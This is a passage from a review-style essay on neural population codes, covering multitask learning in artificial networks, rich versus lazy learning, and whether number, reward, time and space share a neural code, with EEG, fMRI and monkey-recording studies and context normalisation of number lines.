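where C is any constant. Take ten variables, five with a variance of 4 and five with a variance of 1. After 5 examples, the best code gives each of the more variable ones three times as much variance as each of the others. After 100 examples the ratio is 1.3, and after 1,000 it is 1.03. A learner with little data does best to compress the minor variables, since it cannot yet tell whether they matter, and to expand them later. As a result, the best code's dimension should rise during learning, while the correlation between single neurons and task variables should fall.

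Wakhloo and colleagues used different data to test the error formula and this prediction about learning. The formula closely matched the errors of readouts from feedforward networks trained on 500 random tasks. They also tested it on a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, whose statistics violate the theory's assumptions. The formula's predictions were slightly biased there but still explained nearly all the variation in error between layers (R² = 0.988).

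It also worked on existing recordings from two monkeys that viewed images of 64 objects varying in size, position and angle. Readout error was lower in V4, an intermediate visual area, than in the raw pixels, and lower still in inferior temporal cortex, a later area. The clearest geometric change in inferior temporal cortex was a rise in signal–noise factorisation, although Wakhloo and colleagues warn that differences in recording quality between areas could inflate this statistic.

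The evidence for the learning prediction is weaker. It comes from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions, while electrodes recorded from the prefrontal cortex and from CA1, part of the hippocampus. The latent variables were the rat's position and velocity. From the fourth session onwards, dimension rose and correlation fell, as predicted, but before that correlation rose and total dimension fell. Wakhloo and colleagues suggest that the early code was still far from any optimum. This is plausible, but it means that the early sessions cannot support the theory. The dimension of the activity related to position and velocity did rise steadily throughout, as predicted.

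### Training on many tasks

An optimal code is relevant to brains only if some realistic form of learning produces it. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) found that training on several tasks at once is often enough to produce abstract codes, which they define as codes that support generalisation across the values of other variables. In the simplest case, each latent variable has its own axis, which points the same way whatever the values of the other variables, so parallelism is perfect. Machine-learning researchers usually call such codes disentangled or factorised.

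Johnston and Fusi scrambled five latent variables into a code with about 190 dimensions, in which only about 4% of units responded to any one stimulus. A linear readout trained on half of the stimulus range did much worse on the other half. They then fed this code into a feedforward network and trained it on random two-way classifications of the latent variables. Using half of the range, they trained a readout of the last hidden layer's activity to make a new classification, then tested it on the other half.

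Networks trained on a single task compressed their activity onto one line and lost most other information. With eight tasks, the new readout was more than 90% correct on the untrained half. With nine tasks, a linear readout could also recover the values of the latent variables there (r² above 0.8), even though the training had supplied only categories.

Their explanation starts from the answers the network has to produce. For P tasks, these form a list of P values, each +1 or −1, given by sign(Ax), where x now stands for the latent variables and each row of A is one task's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between this list and Wr(x), where r(x) is the hidden activity and W the output weights. It therefore strengthens a component of the hidden activity with the same dimensionality as the answers. Because the tasks all depend on the same D latent variables, their answers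 are correlated, and this dimensionality is only about min(P, D) even when P is large. Once P reaches D, the component has enough dimensions for all the latent variables, and there is little pressure to represent anything else. This argument accounts for the number of dimensions but does not prove that the latent variables lie along straight axes within them, so that claim rests on the simulations.

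When each task applied to only part of the range of stimuli, 14 tasks were still enough to pass both thresholds. Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks that did not follow the latent structure. They divided the latent space into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random, so the answers to one task were nearly unrelated to the answers to another. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code, but networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks did, even when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks.

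### A theorem for noisy evidence

*Disentangling Representations in RNNs through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a stronger result for decisions based on evidence that arrives over time. On each trial, a system receives a series of noisy measurements of D hidden quantities, possibly transformed in a way that loses no information. For each of several straight boundaries, it has to estimate the probability that the true values lie on one side. If the boundaries' directions span all D dimensions, which requires at least D boundaries, any system that does this optimally must encode an estimate of the hidden quantities themselves.

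The proof works backwards from the outputs. After t measurements with noise σ, the best estimate of the true values is their average, μ, which has a standard error of σ/√t. Let boundary i consist of the points where c_i·x = b_i, with c_i of length 1. The probability that the truth lies above it is F((c_i·μ − b_i)√t/σ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Since F always rises, we can invert it and recover from each output the signed distance between μ and that boundary. In two dimensions, the distances from two lines that are not parallel fix a point. In general, with the boundary directions as the rows of a matrix C, the offsets in b and the outputs in ŷ,

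μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [ (σ/√t) F⁻¹(ŷ) + b ].

If the network's output function is tanh, an S-shaped curve very close to a rescaled F, the two curves nearly cancel, so the estimate μ is approximately linear in the activity that drives the outputs.

This argument requires noise, because noise makes the correct degree of confidence depend on how far a point is from a boundary, so the network has to keep track of distances. Without noise, the ideal answer is a definite yes or no, and it is the same for a point just above a boundary as for one far above it.

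The theorem guarantees that some linear readout can recover the estimate everywhere, but a readout trained in one region may not do so, because it may rely on other components of the hidden activity that happen to predict the answer there. Vafidis and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks of 64 units trained on 24 classifications of two hidden quantities. They trained a linear readout on three quadrants of the input space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they trained the readout on all four. The networks had developed a continuous attractor, a two-dimensional sheet of stable states where activity could settle and store the current estimate. Networks trained without input noise did not develop this sheet.

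In both studies, the minimum number of tasks depends on the number of latent variables rather than the number of input channels. Vafidis and colleagues passed their two quantities through a fixed random network with 40 outputs, and the relevant number was still two. Johnston and Fusi needed more than the minimum, eight or nine tasks for five variables, and generalisation in the recurrent networks continued to improve as tasks were added. Generalisation also depends on the kind of task. Networks that only had to judge whether the product of the two quantities exceeded various thresholds generalised less well (r² = 0.71), but alternating these tasks with the straight-boundary ones raised r² to 0.94.

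There is very little animal evidence for any of this. As Johnston and Fusi point out, hardly any experiments have trained animals on more than a couple of distinct tasks.

### Rich and lazy learning

Two networks can learn the same tasks equally well but end up with different codes, depending on the size of their weights before training. If the initial weights are large, the hidden layer already mixes the inputs in so many ways that training mainly has to adjust the output weights. Theorists call this lazy learning. If the initial weights are small, training has to shape the hidden layer's responses to suit the task, which theorists call rich learning.

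Flesch and colleagues compared lazy and rich learning in feedforward networks that judged a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, and their hidden activity largely preserved the two-dimensional grid of positions in both contexts. Rich networks compressed the irrelevant position, so mainly the relevant axis remained in each context, and the two contexts' axes were at right angles. Rich networks were also more robust to noisy inputs. They kept their full accuracy with only three of their six main components, whereas lazy networks needed eight of nine.

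A kind of gating produced this separation. In rich networks, one context signal tended to excite a hidden unit and the other to silence it. Each context therefore had its own group of units, which mainly received the feature relevant in that context. When Flesch and colleagues switched off these specialised units, accuracy dropped to about 70%, while switching off the remaining units did not reduce it.

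In the human version, 32 people decided whether to plant trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness. Leafiness determined the reward in one context and branchiness in the other. Accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% in the scanner. The researchers compared the fMRI patterns with several candidate geometries, including a parallel one in which trees worth planting lay on the same side in both contexts, so one readout would have worked for both. The orthogonal geometry fitted best in dorsolateral prefrontal, mid-cingulate and posterior parietal cortex, and the parallel one did not fit in any of them. In early visual cortex, the patterns mostly followed branchiness in both contexts.

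The irrelevant feature influenced choices less in people whose patterns were closer to the orthogonal geometry (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 across the three regions). This would be expected if the geometry protects against interference, but a correlation across people cannot establish that it does. In the monkey data, recordings from one animal showed the two orthogonal axes clearly, but a single feature, colour, dominated those from the other.

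This orthogonal code is less reusable than the abstract codes of Johnston and Fusi. In the frontal and parietal regions, a classifier that could read leafiness in the context where it mattered could not reliably read it in the other context, because the code had compressed it there. The training would explain this, since each feature was relevant in only one context and people had nothing to gain from keeping it available in the other. In the multitask simulations, by contrast, many tasks depended on each latent variable.

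Flesch and colleagues treat the initial weights as a convenient way to generate different geometries, and do not think that the strength of a brain's initial connections determines which code it uses. They also obtained rich codes from large initial weights by adding a penalty on large weights during training.

### What recurrence adds

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, whereas a deep feedforward network has separate weights for each layer. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for very wide networks. When the task specifies only the final output, the two kinds of network develop the same representations as long as the learning signal is weak. Above a critical signal strength, the recurrent network's activity patterns at different time steps begin to align, but the feedforward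 network's do not. When the task specifies outputs at only some time steps, the recurrent network produces sensible outputs at the others, while the feedforward network's outputs there drift back towards the average.

Weight sharing therefore makes the network tend to reuse the same directions in state space from one time step to the next, even if nobody designed it to. Similar reuse across contexts would help to explain parallel codes, but the theory covers only time steps.

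Keeping tasks on separate axes also does not fully protect them from interfering with each other in a recurrent network. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, built networks whose connections were the sum of many simple components, each of which would produce the dynamics for one task on its own. They chose the components at random, so the tasks' subspaces were almost orthogonal. In a linear network, the tasks would hardly have affected each other.

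But real neurons and most artificial units saturate. Activity in one task's subspace pushes the shared neurons towards their limits, where they respond less to further input, which weakens the dynamics of every other task. With two tasks, the stronger one suppressed the other, but with enough tasks none could dominate and the activity fluctuated chaotically. Slightly strengthening one task's component ended the chaos and selected that task.

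Orthogonal codes may therefore need an extra mechanism to select the current task. Marschall and colleagues constructed their networks instead of training them, and they left out tasks that share parts, which are the most relevant to generalisation. The journal's reviewers judged the evidence solid but asked whether the fluctuations were chaotic and whether inputs alone could switch between tasks.

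### When similar tasks interfere

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that people found two tasks harder to learn when the tasks had the same structure. The paper had predicted the opposite, which is what should happen if training on related tasks produces reusable codes.

Their participants predicted whether seeds would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the outcome depended on the amounts of water and sunlight, shown by the opacity of a drop and a sun. For the other, it depended on the horizontal and vertical position of a dot. Every trial showed both pairs of features, and a picture of the seed indicated which pair to use. In the same-structure group, both kinds of seed grew when their two features had roughly equal values. In the different-structure group, this rule held for water and sunlight, but in the position task seeds grew when one coordinate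 was high and the other correspondingly low. The 288 training trials switched unpredictably between the two tasks.

Among the 54 people analysed, the same-structure group averaged 60.4% correct during training and the different-structure group 66.6%, a large difference by the usual standards (d = 0.80). In a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The two groups classified combinations they had not seen before equally well, averaging 66% correct. The shared structure thus slowed learning but had no measurable effect on generalisation.

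The researchers also recorded magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head. They placed the stimuli from both tasks on one map, as if water and horizontal position were the same variable. During training, stimuli close together on this map evoked more similar activity than distant stimuli in the same-structure group. In the different-structure group, nearby stimuli evoked less similar activity than distant ones. By the test, this was also true in the same-structure group.

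The researchers interpret the change as the brain learning to separate two codes that initially overlapped, and they describe the separated codes as orthogonal or independent. But orthogonal axes should produce little relationship between the map and the neural distances, and a clearly negative relationship fits a partly reversed axis better. The data show that the codes moved apart but leave their final arrangement uncertain.

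A feedforward network helped to explain the slower learning. When its inputs coded the two pairs of features along orthogonal directions, shared structure made no difference, because nothing connected water with horizontal position. Shared structure made learning much easier when the input codes were identical, but partly overlapping codes reproduced the interference seen in people. With partial overlap, the network had to separate the two codes whether or not the rules matched. It did so more slowly when they matched, probably because an overlapping code then often gives the right answer, leaving fewer errors to drive the separation. The weakness of this explanation is that the simulation can produce slower learning, faster learning or no difference depending on the assumed overlap, and the only independent evidence about the overlap in people is the MEG result from early training.

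The finding limits the multitask theories but does not contradict them. Those theories consider tasks that share latent variables, whereas the tasks here shared only a rule, applied to different variables, one pair of which was always a distraction. The theories also describe the codes that suit a given amount of data or that emerge after training succeeds, but a code that is best in the end may be slow to learn.

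The training schedule also matters. Holton and colleagues, whose learners finished one set of plants before starting the next, found faster learning when the rules were similar. *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Viganò and colleagues, 2025) directly compared mixing the tasks with teaching them one after the other. When the tasks were mixed, similar structure again hurt performance. When they were taught one after the other, similar structure improved performance and helped transfer, but only for people who learned the conceptual task before the spatial one.

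## Whether number, value, time and space share one neural code

Number, duration, distance and reward value all run from less to more. If a brain represented them along one coding axis, a readout trained to recognise a large number could also recognise a large reward. Hamamouche (2019) traces this idea to experiments in which rats learned a rule about time and then applied it to number. These results led Meck and Church to suggest in 1983 that a single system processes both time and number.

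In *A theory of magnitude* (2003), Walsh extended the idea to space. He proposed that time, space and quantity belong to one generalised magnitude system, centred on the parietal cortex, which gives them a common metric for guiding action. Catching a ball, for instance, requires estimating both distance and time. According to *Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses*, the theory predicts that "more" in one domain goes with "more" in another, and that magnitudes interfere when someone processes two at once. In a population code, an increase in any magnitude should therefore move activity in roughly the same direction. Coding axes at right angles or in opposite directions would count against a common metric, even if one brain area contained them all.

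Most brain imaging tests only whether magnitudes share a location, which is a weaker claim than that they share a code. *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain* cites overlapping activity for every pairing of space, time and number, in parietal and other regions. But overlap can hide differences in function. *A MEG Study on the Processing of Time and Quantity* linked the right intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex, to response times when people compared numbers, and other parietal areas to performance when they compared durations.

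### The number line in EEG recordings

Spitzer, Waschke and Summerfield (2017), in *Selective overweighting of larger magnitudes during noisy numerical comparison*, looked at patterns of activity instead of locations. They showed 24 people streams of ten red or green digits from 1 to 6, at about three per second, and asked which colour had the higher average. From about 200 to 700 milliseconds after a digit appeared, digits close in value evoked more similar EEG patterns than digits far apart, whatever their colours.

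This distance effect could partly reflect the digits' shapes, because the analysis did not measure how alike two different digits look. Marlair, Crollen and Lochy (2022), in *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect*, reduced this problem by mixing digits, number words, dot patterns and finger configurations. Participants saw six items per second, and every fifth item showed a different number from the rest. The brain's response at the frequency of this change was nearly twice as large when the two numbers were far apart, such as 2 and 8, as when they were neighbours, such as 2 and 3. Spitzer and colleagues, however, found no distance effect in the EEG patterns evoked by spoken numbers, although people weighted them much like written ones.

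The spacing of a neural number line need not be even. Spitzer and colleagues described it with the formula

v = sign(x + b) · |x + b|^k,

where x is the digit rescaled to run from −1 to 1, b is a bias towards large or small numbers, and k sets the spacing. If b is 0 and k is 1, the six digits are evenly spaced. If k is 2, they move to −1, −0.36, −0.04, 0.04, 0.36 and 1, so 5 and 6 are eight times as far apart as 3 and 4. Values of k below 1 compress the ends of the line instead.

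The average k was 1.95 for people's choices and 2.52 for the EEG patterns. Both also showed a bias towards large numbers. This stretching distorts the true averages, but in simulations it improved accuracy when there was noise in how the numbers were combined. A second experiment, with 21 people, supported this explanation. The k for their choices rose from 1.60 to 3.40 when they had to keep track of several comparisons at once.

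If the EEG number line is the one people use to decide, it should compress when their choices do. *EEG-representational geometries and psychometric distortions in approximate numerical judgment* (Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer, 2022) tested this with 30 people, who did two tasks on identical streams of digits from 1 to 9. In one, they compared the averages of the red and blue digits. In the other, they ignored colour and judged whether the overall average was above 5. Choices were stretched in the comparison task (k = 1.82) and mildly compressed in the averaging task (k = 0.82). Appelhoff (2024) found the same contrast in the choices of 586 people.

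The EEG number line did not show the same change. Its average k was 3.05 in the comparison task and 3.81 in the averaging task, which was not a significant difference. The averaging estimate is uncertain, because a stretched line did not fit those data significantly better than an even one, but there was no sign of compression. Some later stage must therefore reduce the influence of extreme numbers, and the spacing of an EEG number line does not reliably predict how people will use the numbers.

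### Digits and rewarded images

The most direct evidence for a code shared between different magnitudes comes from Luyckx, Nili and colleagues (2019), in *Neural structure mapping in human probabilistic reward learning*. They recorded EEG from 46 people during two tasks. In one, participants saw streams of orange and blue digits from 1 to 6, and about half reported which colour had the higher average while the rest reported which had the lower.

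The other task used six pictures of donkeys in different colours, each of which paid a fixed reward with its own probability, from 0.05 to 0.95. Participants learned by trial and error which donkeys paid well, then repeatedly chose between two shown one after the other. The experiment never paired the donkeys with numbers. The researchers estimated each person's current opinion of a donkey with a standard learning rule,

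V ← V + α(R − V),

where V is the estimated value, R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. They then ranked the donkeys from 1 to 6 by these values.

Next they built a 12 × 12 table of distances between the EEG patterns for the six digits and the six donkeys. The 36 distances between a digit and a donkey test whether the two tasks share a code. If they do, digit 3 should be closest to donkey 3, a little further from donkeys 2 and 4, and furthest from donkey 6. The distances followed this pattern reliably from about 300 to 650 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared. The effect remained when they removed any one digit and its matching donkey, including the pair ranked 6, which stood out most.

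A correlation of this kind could arise without a shared axis. If the digits and donkeys lay on two evenly spaced lines that crossed at right angles in the middle, their distances would still correlate at about 0.4 with the predicted ones, because items at the end of one line are far from everything on the other. But digit 6 would then be equally close to the best and worst donkeys. In the recordings, it was closer to the best, and digit 1 was closer to the worst. The voltage over the centre and back of the scalp also tended to rise with both number and reward probability. These results point to at least a partly shared axis.

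Luyckx and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the shared pattern needed. They broke the EEG data into components and removed them step by step. With three components left, the match between digits and donkeys was as strong as in the full data. It was somewhat weaker with two and much weaker with one. A map of the distances may explain this. Its main axis ran from low to high, but a second axis separated the extremes, such as 1 and 6, from the middle, such as 3 and 4, especially for the donkeys. This second axis may reflect certainty, since a very good or very bad donkey makes the choice easy. Because EEG blurs signals from large areas of cortex, the underlying code could have more dimensions.

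The link to behaviour is mixed. The pattern of a person's choices between numbers helped to predict their EEG distances for both digits and donkeys, whereas their choices between donkeys helped to predict only the donkey distances. Luyckx and colleagues suggest that people used their sense of number to organise the donkeys. On average, the neural lines for digits and donkeys were also stretched by almost the same amount (k = 1.73 and 1.72). But people whose choices showed a more stretched number line had a more stretched neural line for digits (correlation 0.57) and not for donkeys (−0.13). If each person reused their own number line for reward, the correlation should have appeared for donkeys too.

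### A shared magnitude or a shared evaluation

The journal's reviewers asked whether the match might reflect something the brain does in both tasks, such as comparing quantities, rather than a common code for magnitude. Luyckx and colleagues replied that a comparison signal should depend on the difference between the two donkeys and appear mainly after the second, but they had found an equally strong effect after the first. They also argued that a certainty signal would put 1 and 6 together, whereas the strongest part of the shared pattern put them at opposite ends.

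This reply makes a direct comparison of the two donkeys unlikely, but the shared signal could still represent either magnitude or how strongly a stimulus should influence the coming decision. The scalp voltage that rose with number and reward is the kind of signal that other researchers have linked to the strength of evidence. With digits from 1 to 9, Appelhoff and colleagues found that this voltage was larger for both very small and very large numbers, as expected of a signal of evidence strength. But in the study by Luyckx and colleagues, the voltage tended to rise with number even when people were looking for the lower average. Digits and donkeys also still shared a pattern after the researchers statistically removed the voltage. Evidence strength therefore probably explains only part of the match.

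### Why a shared code could speed up learning

Luyckx and colleagues used a small artificial feedforward network to show what a brain might gain from sharing a code. Two separate groups of 20 inputs fed the same ten hidden units. They first trained the network to turn six input patterns, arriving through one group, into six random output patterns. They then retrained it with six new patterns arriving through the other group.

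The new patterns formed an ordered series, in which each differed from the next by a few reversed features, so patterns further apart in the series were less alike. The network learned them faster if the first set had formed a similar series than if it had been random, even though the two series had different features. This benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights between the hidden units and the outputs before retraining. Those weights had apparently stored a way of reading an ordered series, so the network only had to map the new inputs onto it. After retraining, the hidden activity for the two sets also matched, but only if both sets were ordered and the output weights had stayed intact.

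The shuffling is an intervention, and it shows that the benefit depended on the output weights. But in their reply to the reviewers, Luyckx and colleagues describe the network as a proof of concept, not a simulation of the human experiment. The human experiment could not test for faster learning because every participant already knew how numbers work.

### Separate neurons for time and distance

Recordings from single neurons, by contrast, suggest that duration and distance are encoded separately. Genovesio, Tsujimoto and Wise (2012), in *Encoding Goals but Not Abstract Magnitude in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from monkeys that compared a red and a blue stimulus, by duration in one task and by distance in another. Some neurons encoded which stimulus had lasted longer, and others encoded which had been further away. The two groups were intermixed in the same part of the cortex,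 so a brain scan would have shown a single region active in both tasks.

The tasks did share a code for the goal, the stimulus the monkey was about to choose. According to *Interference between Space and Time Estimations*, 92% of the goal cells preferred the same colour in both tasks and in a control task that involved no judgement of magnitude. Time and distance could therefore interfere when the animal chooses, without sharing a code when it judges them. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, also found a decision code that was independent of the magnitudes being compared. Monkeys judged whether two displays contained the same number of items, and their prefrontal cortex represented "same" or "different" in a low-dimensional subspace.

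Separate cells for duration and distance can rule out a shared axis, depending on how separate they are. If one neuron responds only to duration and another only to distance, the two coding axes are at right angles, and a readout trained on duration alone would fail on distance.

However, researchers usually sort cells into groups by testing each one separately, which can miss weak responses. For example, a population might contain 10 neurons that respond strongly to duration alone, 10 that respond strongly to distance alone, and 80 that respond to both at 30% of that strength. Single-cell tests might detect only the 20 strong ones, which would look like two separate groups. Yet the cosine between the population's two coding axes would be 0.42, so the codes would partly overlap. Training a readout on the duration responses of all recorded cells and testing it on distance would reveal this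 overlap.

EEG can lead to the opposite error because each electrode sums the activity of many neurons. If one group of neurons responded to number and another, mixed in with it, responded to reward, the electrode would record the same rise in voltage for both. The match between the EEG signals for digits and donkeys is therefore compatible with separate cells like those Genovesio and colleagues reported. The two studies also involved different magnitudes and species, so neither refutes the other.

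Single cells can link different symbols for the same quantity. Diester and Nieder (2007), in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, trained monkeys to match visual shapes with numbers of items. Many prefrontal neurons then responded to a shape according to the number it stood for, though few parietal neurons did. But a shape and a set of dots that both mean "three" express the same magnitude in two formats, so sharing a code between them is a smaller step than sharing one between number and time.

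### Learning to align dots and numerals

In an artificial network, researchers can watch two formats come to share a code. In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, Strock, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a network modelled on the brain's visual pathway to pick which of two pictures contained more dots. They then trained two versions of it to connect dots with handwritten numerals. One learned to choose the larger of a numeral and a set of dots, and the other learned to give a numeral and the matching set of dots the same label. Finally, the researchers tested both versions on comparing two numerals, a task neither had been trained on.

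| After learning to connect the formats | By comparing them | By shared labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on pairs of numerals (chance is 50%) | 82% | 59% |
| Correlation between the dot and numeral number lines | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Average distance between the lines, relative to their length | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The likely reason is that a network can learn that "7" and seven dots have the same name without placing them between six and eight, but to compare a numeral with dots, it has to put both on one scale.

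Strock and colleagues call alignment the mechanism behind the transfer, but their evidence is correlational. The two kinds of training differed in more than alignment, and the researchers did not move the number lines apart to test whether transfer suffered. The next stage of training also complicates their account. When the network with shared labels was trained to compare numerals, its two number lines became much better aligned (correlation 0.92), but it got worse at comparing dots, so good alignment along one axis was not enough to preserve the earlier skill.

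### Neurons tuned to a position

In most of the codes described so far, activity moves along a line as a magnitude grows. A population can also contain cells tuned to particular values, so that one responds most to "second" and another to "fourth". *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* (Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin, 2026) looked for such tuning with high-resolution fMRI. Ten people watched a marker move along a winding chain of shapes, from the first position to the seventh and back. In eight of them, patches of parietal and premotor cortex responded most to particular positions, usually one of the first four. Tuning was broader for later positions.

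The researchers found similar tuning for the alphabet when all the letters were on screen and a highlight moved from A to G, which resembles the marker on the chain, but not when the letters appeared one at a time. The code may therefore represent position in a visible row more than order in general.

Hofstetter and colleagues also found position tuning in a network they had trained only to classify photographs. Of its 37,632 units, 345 met their criteria, and the tuning held for longer chains. But the effect was weak. A classifier using these units to tell the first position from the others was right only 54% of the time. The position units also overlapped little with the network's number units, even though "fourth" and "four" are closely related.

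If cells are tuned to positions, one group after another becomes active as the marker moves along the chain, so the population's state follows a curve instead of the straight line produced by a single coding axis. A linear readout can still recover the order by giving larger weights to cells that prefer later positions. Neighbouring positions also evoke similar patterns, because their cells' responses overlap. A distance effect in EEG could therefore come from tuned cells, a single coding axis or a mixture of the two.

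## Number lines in people and in a recurrent network doing the same task

The number 33 is large among numbers from 25 to 35 and small among numbers from 30 to 40. A brain could handle this by keeping 33 at a fixed place on one number line and changing the threshold for "large", or by changing the place of 33. In both people and a trained network, the place of a number changed with its range, according to *contextMagnitude*, the public code for *Neural state space alignment for magnitude generalisation in humans and recurrent networks* (Sheahan, Luyckx and colleagues, 2021). Each range had its own number line, centred on the middle of the range. The lines were parallel and equally long, even though one range was wider than the others.

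Luyckx had already described the human experiment in a 2020 thesis and called the results preliminary. The thesis and the published work both report parallel, recentred lines, but differ slightly on the lines' lengths.

### The comparison task

Thirty-eight adults watched two-digit numbers appear on a screen one at a time, each for half a second. Most were white and some were coloured. For every coloured number, participants pressed one key if it was larger than the last coloured number and another if it was smaller. Two to four white numbers separated consecutive coloured numbers, so participants had to remember the last coloured number for several seconds. They also pressed the space bar if a white number matched the last coloured number, which gave them a reason to attend to the white numbers.

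The coloured numbers came from one of three ranges: 25 to 35, 30 to 40, or 25 to 40. Each range had its own colour and was used for a block of 120 numbers, while the white numbers always ranged from 25 to 40. Participants completed eight blocks per range in random order. Each person made 696 scored comparisons, about 21 for each number in the narrow ranges and 14 or 15 for each number in the wide one. A tone after each response indicated whether it was correct.

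Someone with a perfect memory could ignore the ranges. If a is the current number, b the previous one and c the centre of the range, then

(a − c) − (b − c) = a − b.

Subtracting the centre of the range from both numbers leaves their difference unchanged, and dividing both by the range's width does not change which is larger. The task can therefore be solved without normalisation.

Knowing the range helps only on trials where a person has forgotten b. If the same number never appears twice in a row, a person who answers "larger" to every number above the centre of the current range will be right about 77% of the time. In the narrow ranges, using 32.5, the centre of all the numbers in the experiment, would give about 72%. Tracking the current range therefore improves accuracy by about five percentage points on these trials.

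People still seem to have used the current range. They answered 94% of comparisons correctly, in 675 milliseconds on average. Luyckx found that accuracy depended on the gap between the two coloured numbers, as expected, but also on how far they lay from the centre of their range. The centre of the current range explained the pattern of errors better than the centre of all the numbers. Response times depended on the gap but showed no reliable effect of distance from the centre.

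The EEG contained signals related to both cues. From about 250 milliseconds after a coloured number appeared, the voltage over the back of the head varied with the gap between that number and the previous one. At about the same time, the voltage over the right front of the head varied with the current number's distance from the centre of its range.

### Parallel lines in the EEG

Soon after a number appeared, the EEG distances in Luyckx's 38 × 38 table mainly reflected how similar the digits looked. From about 400 milliseconds, they also reflected context and relative magnitude. The raw voltage over the back right of the head varied with magnitude earlier, between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

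In a three-dimensional map of the distances at about 500 to 800 milliseconds, the first two dimensions separated the three contexts, which lay roughly at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Along the third dimension, the numbers in each context ran from small to large. The triangle suggests that the brain treated the contexts as three distinct categories. If the contexts had differed only in the average size of their numbers, the wide range, with its centre at 32.5, would have fallen midway between the other two.

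Context and magnitude had separate dimensions, so changing the context did not push activity towards "more" or "less", unlike in the absolute-scale arrangement of the earlier example.

The straight lines that Luyckx fitted to each person's distances are consistent with the map. For every pair of contexts, the cosines of the angles between the lines were reliably above 0 and on average close to 1. The statistical test rules out lines that are typically at right angles, but lines 60° apart (cosine 0.5) would also have given a positive result. The claim that the lines are parallel therefore depends on the averages.

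### Recentring and rescaling

A number line can adapt to its context in two ways. Let n be a number and x its position on the line:

x = g(n − a).

In an absolute code, a and g are the same in every context. Subtractive normalisation sets a to the centre of the current range, which recentres the line. Divisive normalisation makes g inversely proportional to the width of the range, which gives all the lines the same length. For the ranges in this experiment, the positions would be:

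| Number and range | Absolute | Recentred | Recentred and rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 in 25–35 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 35 in 30–40 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 in 25–40 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 40 in 25–40 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

The absolute column measures distance from 32.5, and the last column divides by half the width of the range.

Luyckx fitted a straight trend to the magnitude dimension of the group's map in one context and used it to predict the other two. The total squared error was 0.31 when numbers were on a relative scale, from the bottom to the top of their range, and 0.92 when they were on an absolute scale. This is good evidence against a purely absolute code, but it may be weak evidence about the length of the lines. If a noiseless code recentred its lines without rescaling them, and Luyckx carried over the height of each fitted trend as well as its slope, the relative scale would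 still have only about a seventh of the absolute scale's error.

Luyckx tested line length more directly by comparing a relative model, in which all the lines were equally long, with an absolute model, in which the line for the wide range was about 45% longer than the others. The relative model fit far better overall and was the better model for an estimated 99% of participants.

When Luyckx let the three lengths vary freely, they averaged 0.95 for the wide range, 0.89 for 25 to 35 and 0.90 for 30 to 40, a statistically reliable difference. The line for the wide range was therefore about 6% longer than the others, whereas an absolute scale would have made it 45% longer. Unequal numbers of trials probably did not cause the difference, because Luyckx had balanced them when calculating the distances. The thesis says the result needs further investigation. In the published account, Sheahan and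 colleagues describe the lines as having the same length, which is a fair approximation if normalisation was nearly complete.

Incomplete normalisation would not be unusual. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing rewards, made while monkeys chose between amounts of juice. The neural code adjusted only partly to the rewards available in the current block, and the monkeys' choices showed a similar partial adjustment.

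The evidence for rescaling in people's choices is weak. Luyckx compared models in which accuracy depended on either the absolute or the relative gap between two numbers. A gap of 3, for example, covers 30% of a narrow range but 20% of the wide one. The probability that the relative model was more common among participants was 0.64 for accuracy and 0.57 for response times, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Luyckx interprets these results as normalisation in behaviour, but they barely favour the relative model.

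### When the length of a line matters

Recentring is enough for a readout that only has to choose between "more" and "less". With a threshold at 0, the answer is "more" whenever n is greater than a, for any positive g. If one line is shorter than another, its numbers lie closer to the threshold and noise will cause more errors, but the threshold is still in the right place.

The length of the number line matters when a readout has to judge how much larger one number is than another. If the lines for a wide and a narrow range are equally long, a gap of 3 in the wide range covers the same distance as a gap of 2 in the narrow one. A readout that had learned to estimate gaps in the narrow range would therefore underestimate those in the wide range by a third. Rescaling the lines in this way would help someone judge how unusual a number is for its context, but would mislead them about the actual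 difference between two numbers.

Neurons that encode economic value raise the same problem. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rates of certain cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex rise linearly with the value of an offered juice. The slope is inversely proportional to the range of values on offer, as divisive normalisation predicts. Suppose one juice's value varies from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 5. An offer worth 4 would produce 40% of the maximum increase in firing for the first juice and 80% for the second. A circuit that simply compared the two firing rates would select the second, although both offers are worth the same.

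Monkeys did not make this mistake. Their preferences stayed the same when the range of values changed, so the researchers conclude that the decision circuit corrects for the change in slope. If people use a rescaled number line to estimate differences, some later stage must make a similar correction, for example by using larger readout weights in the wide context.

### Other explanations of the human result

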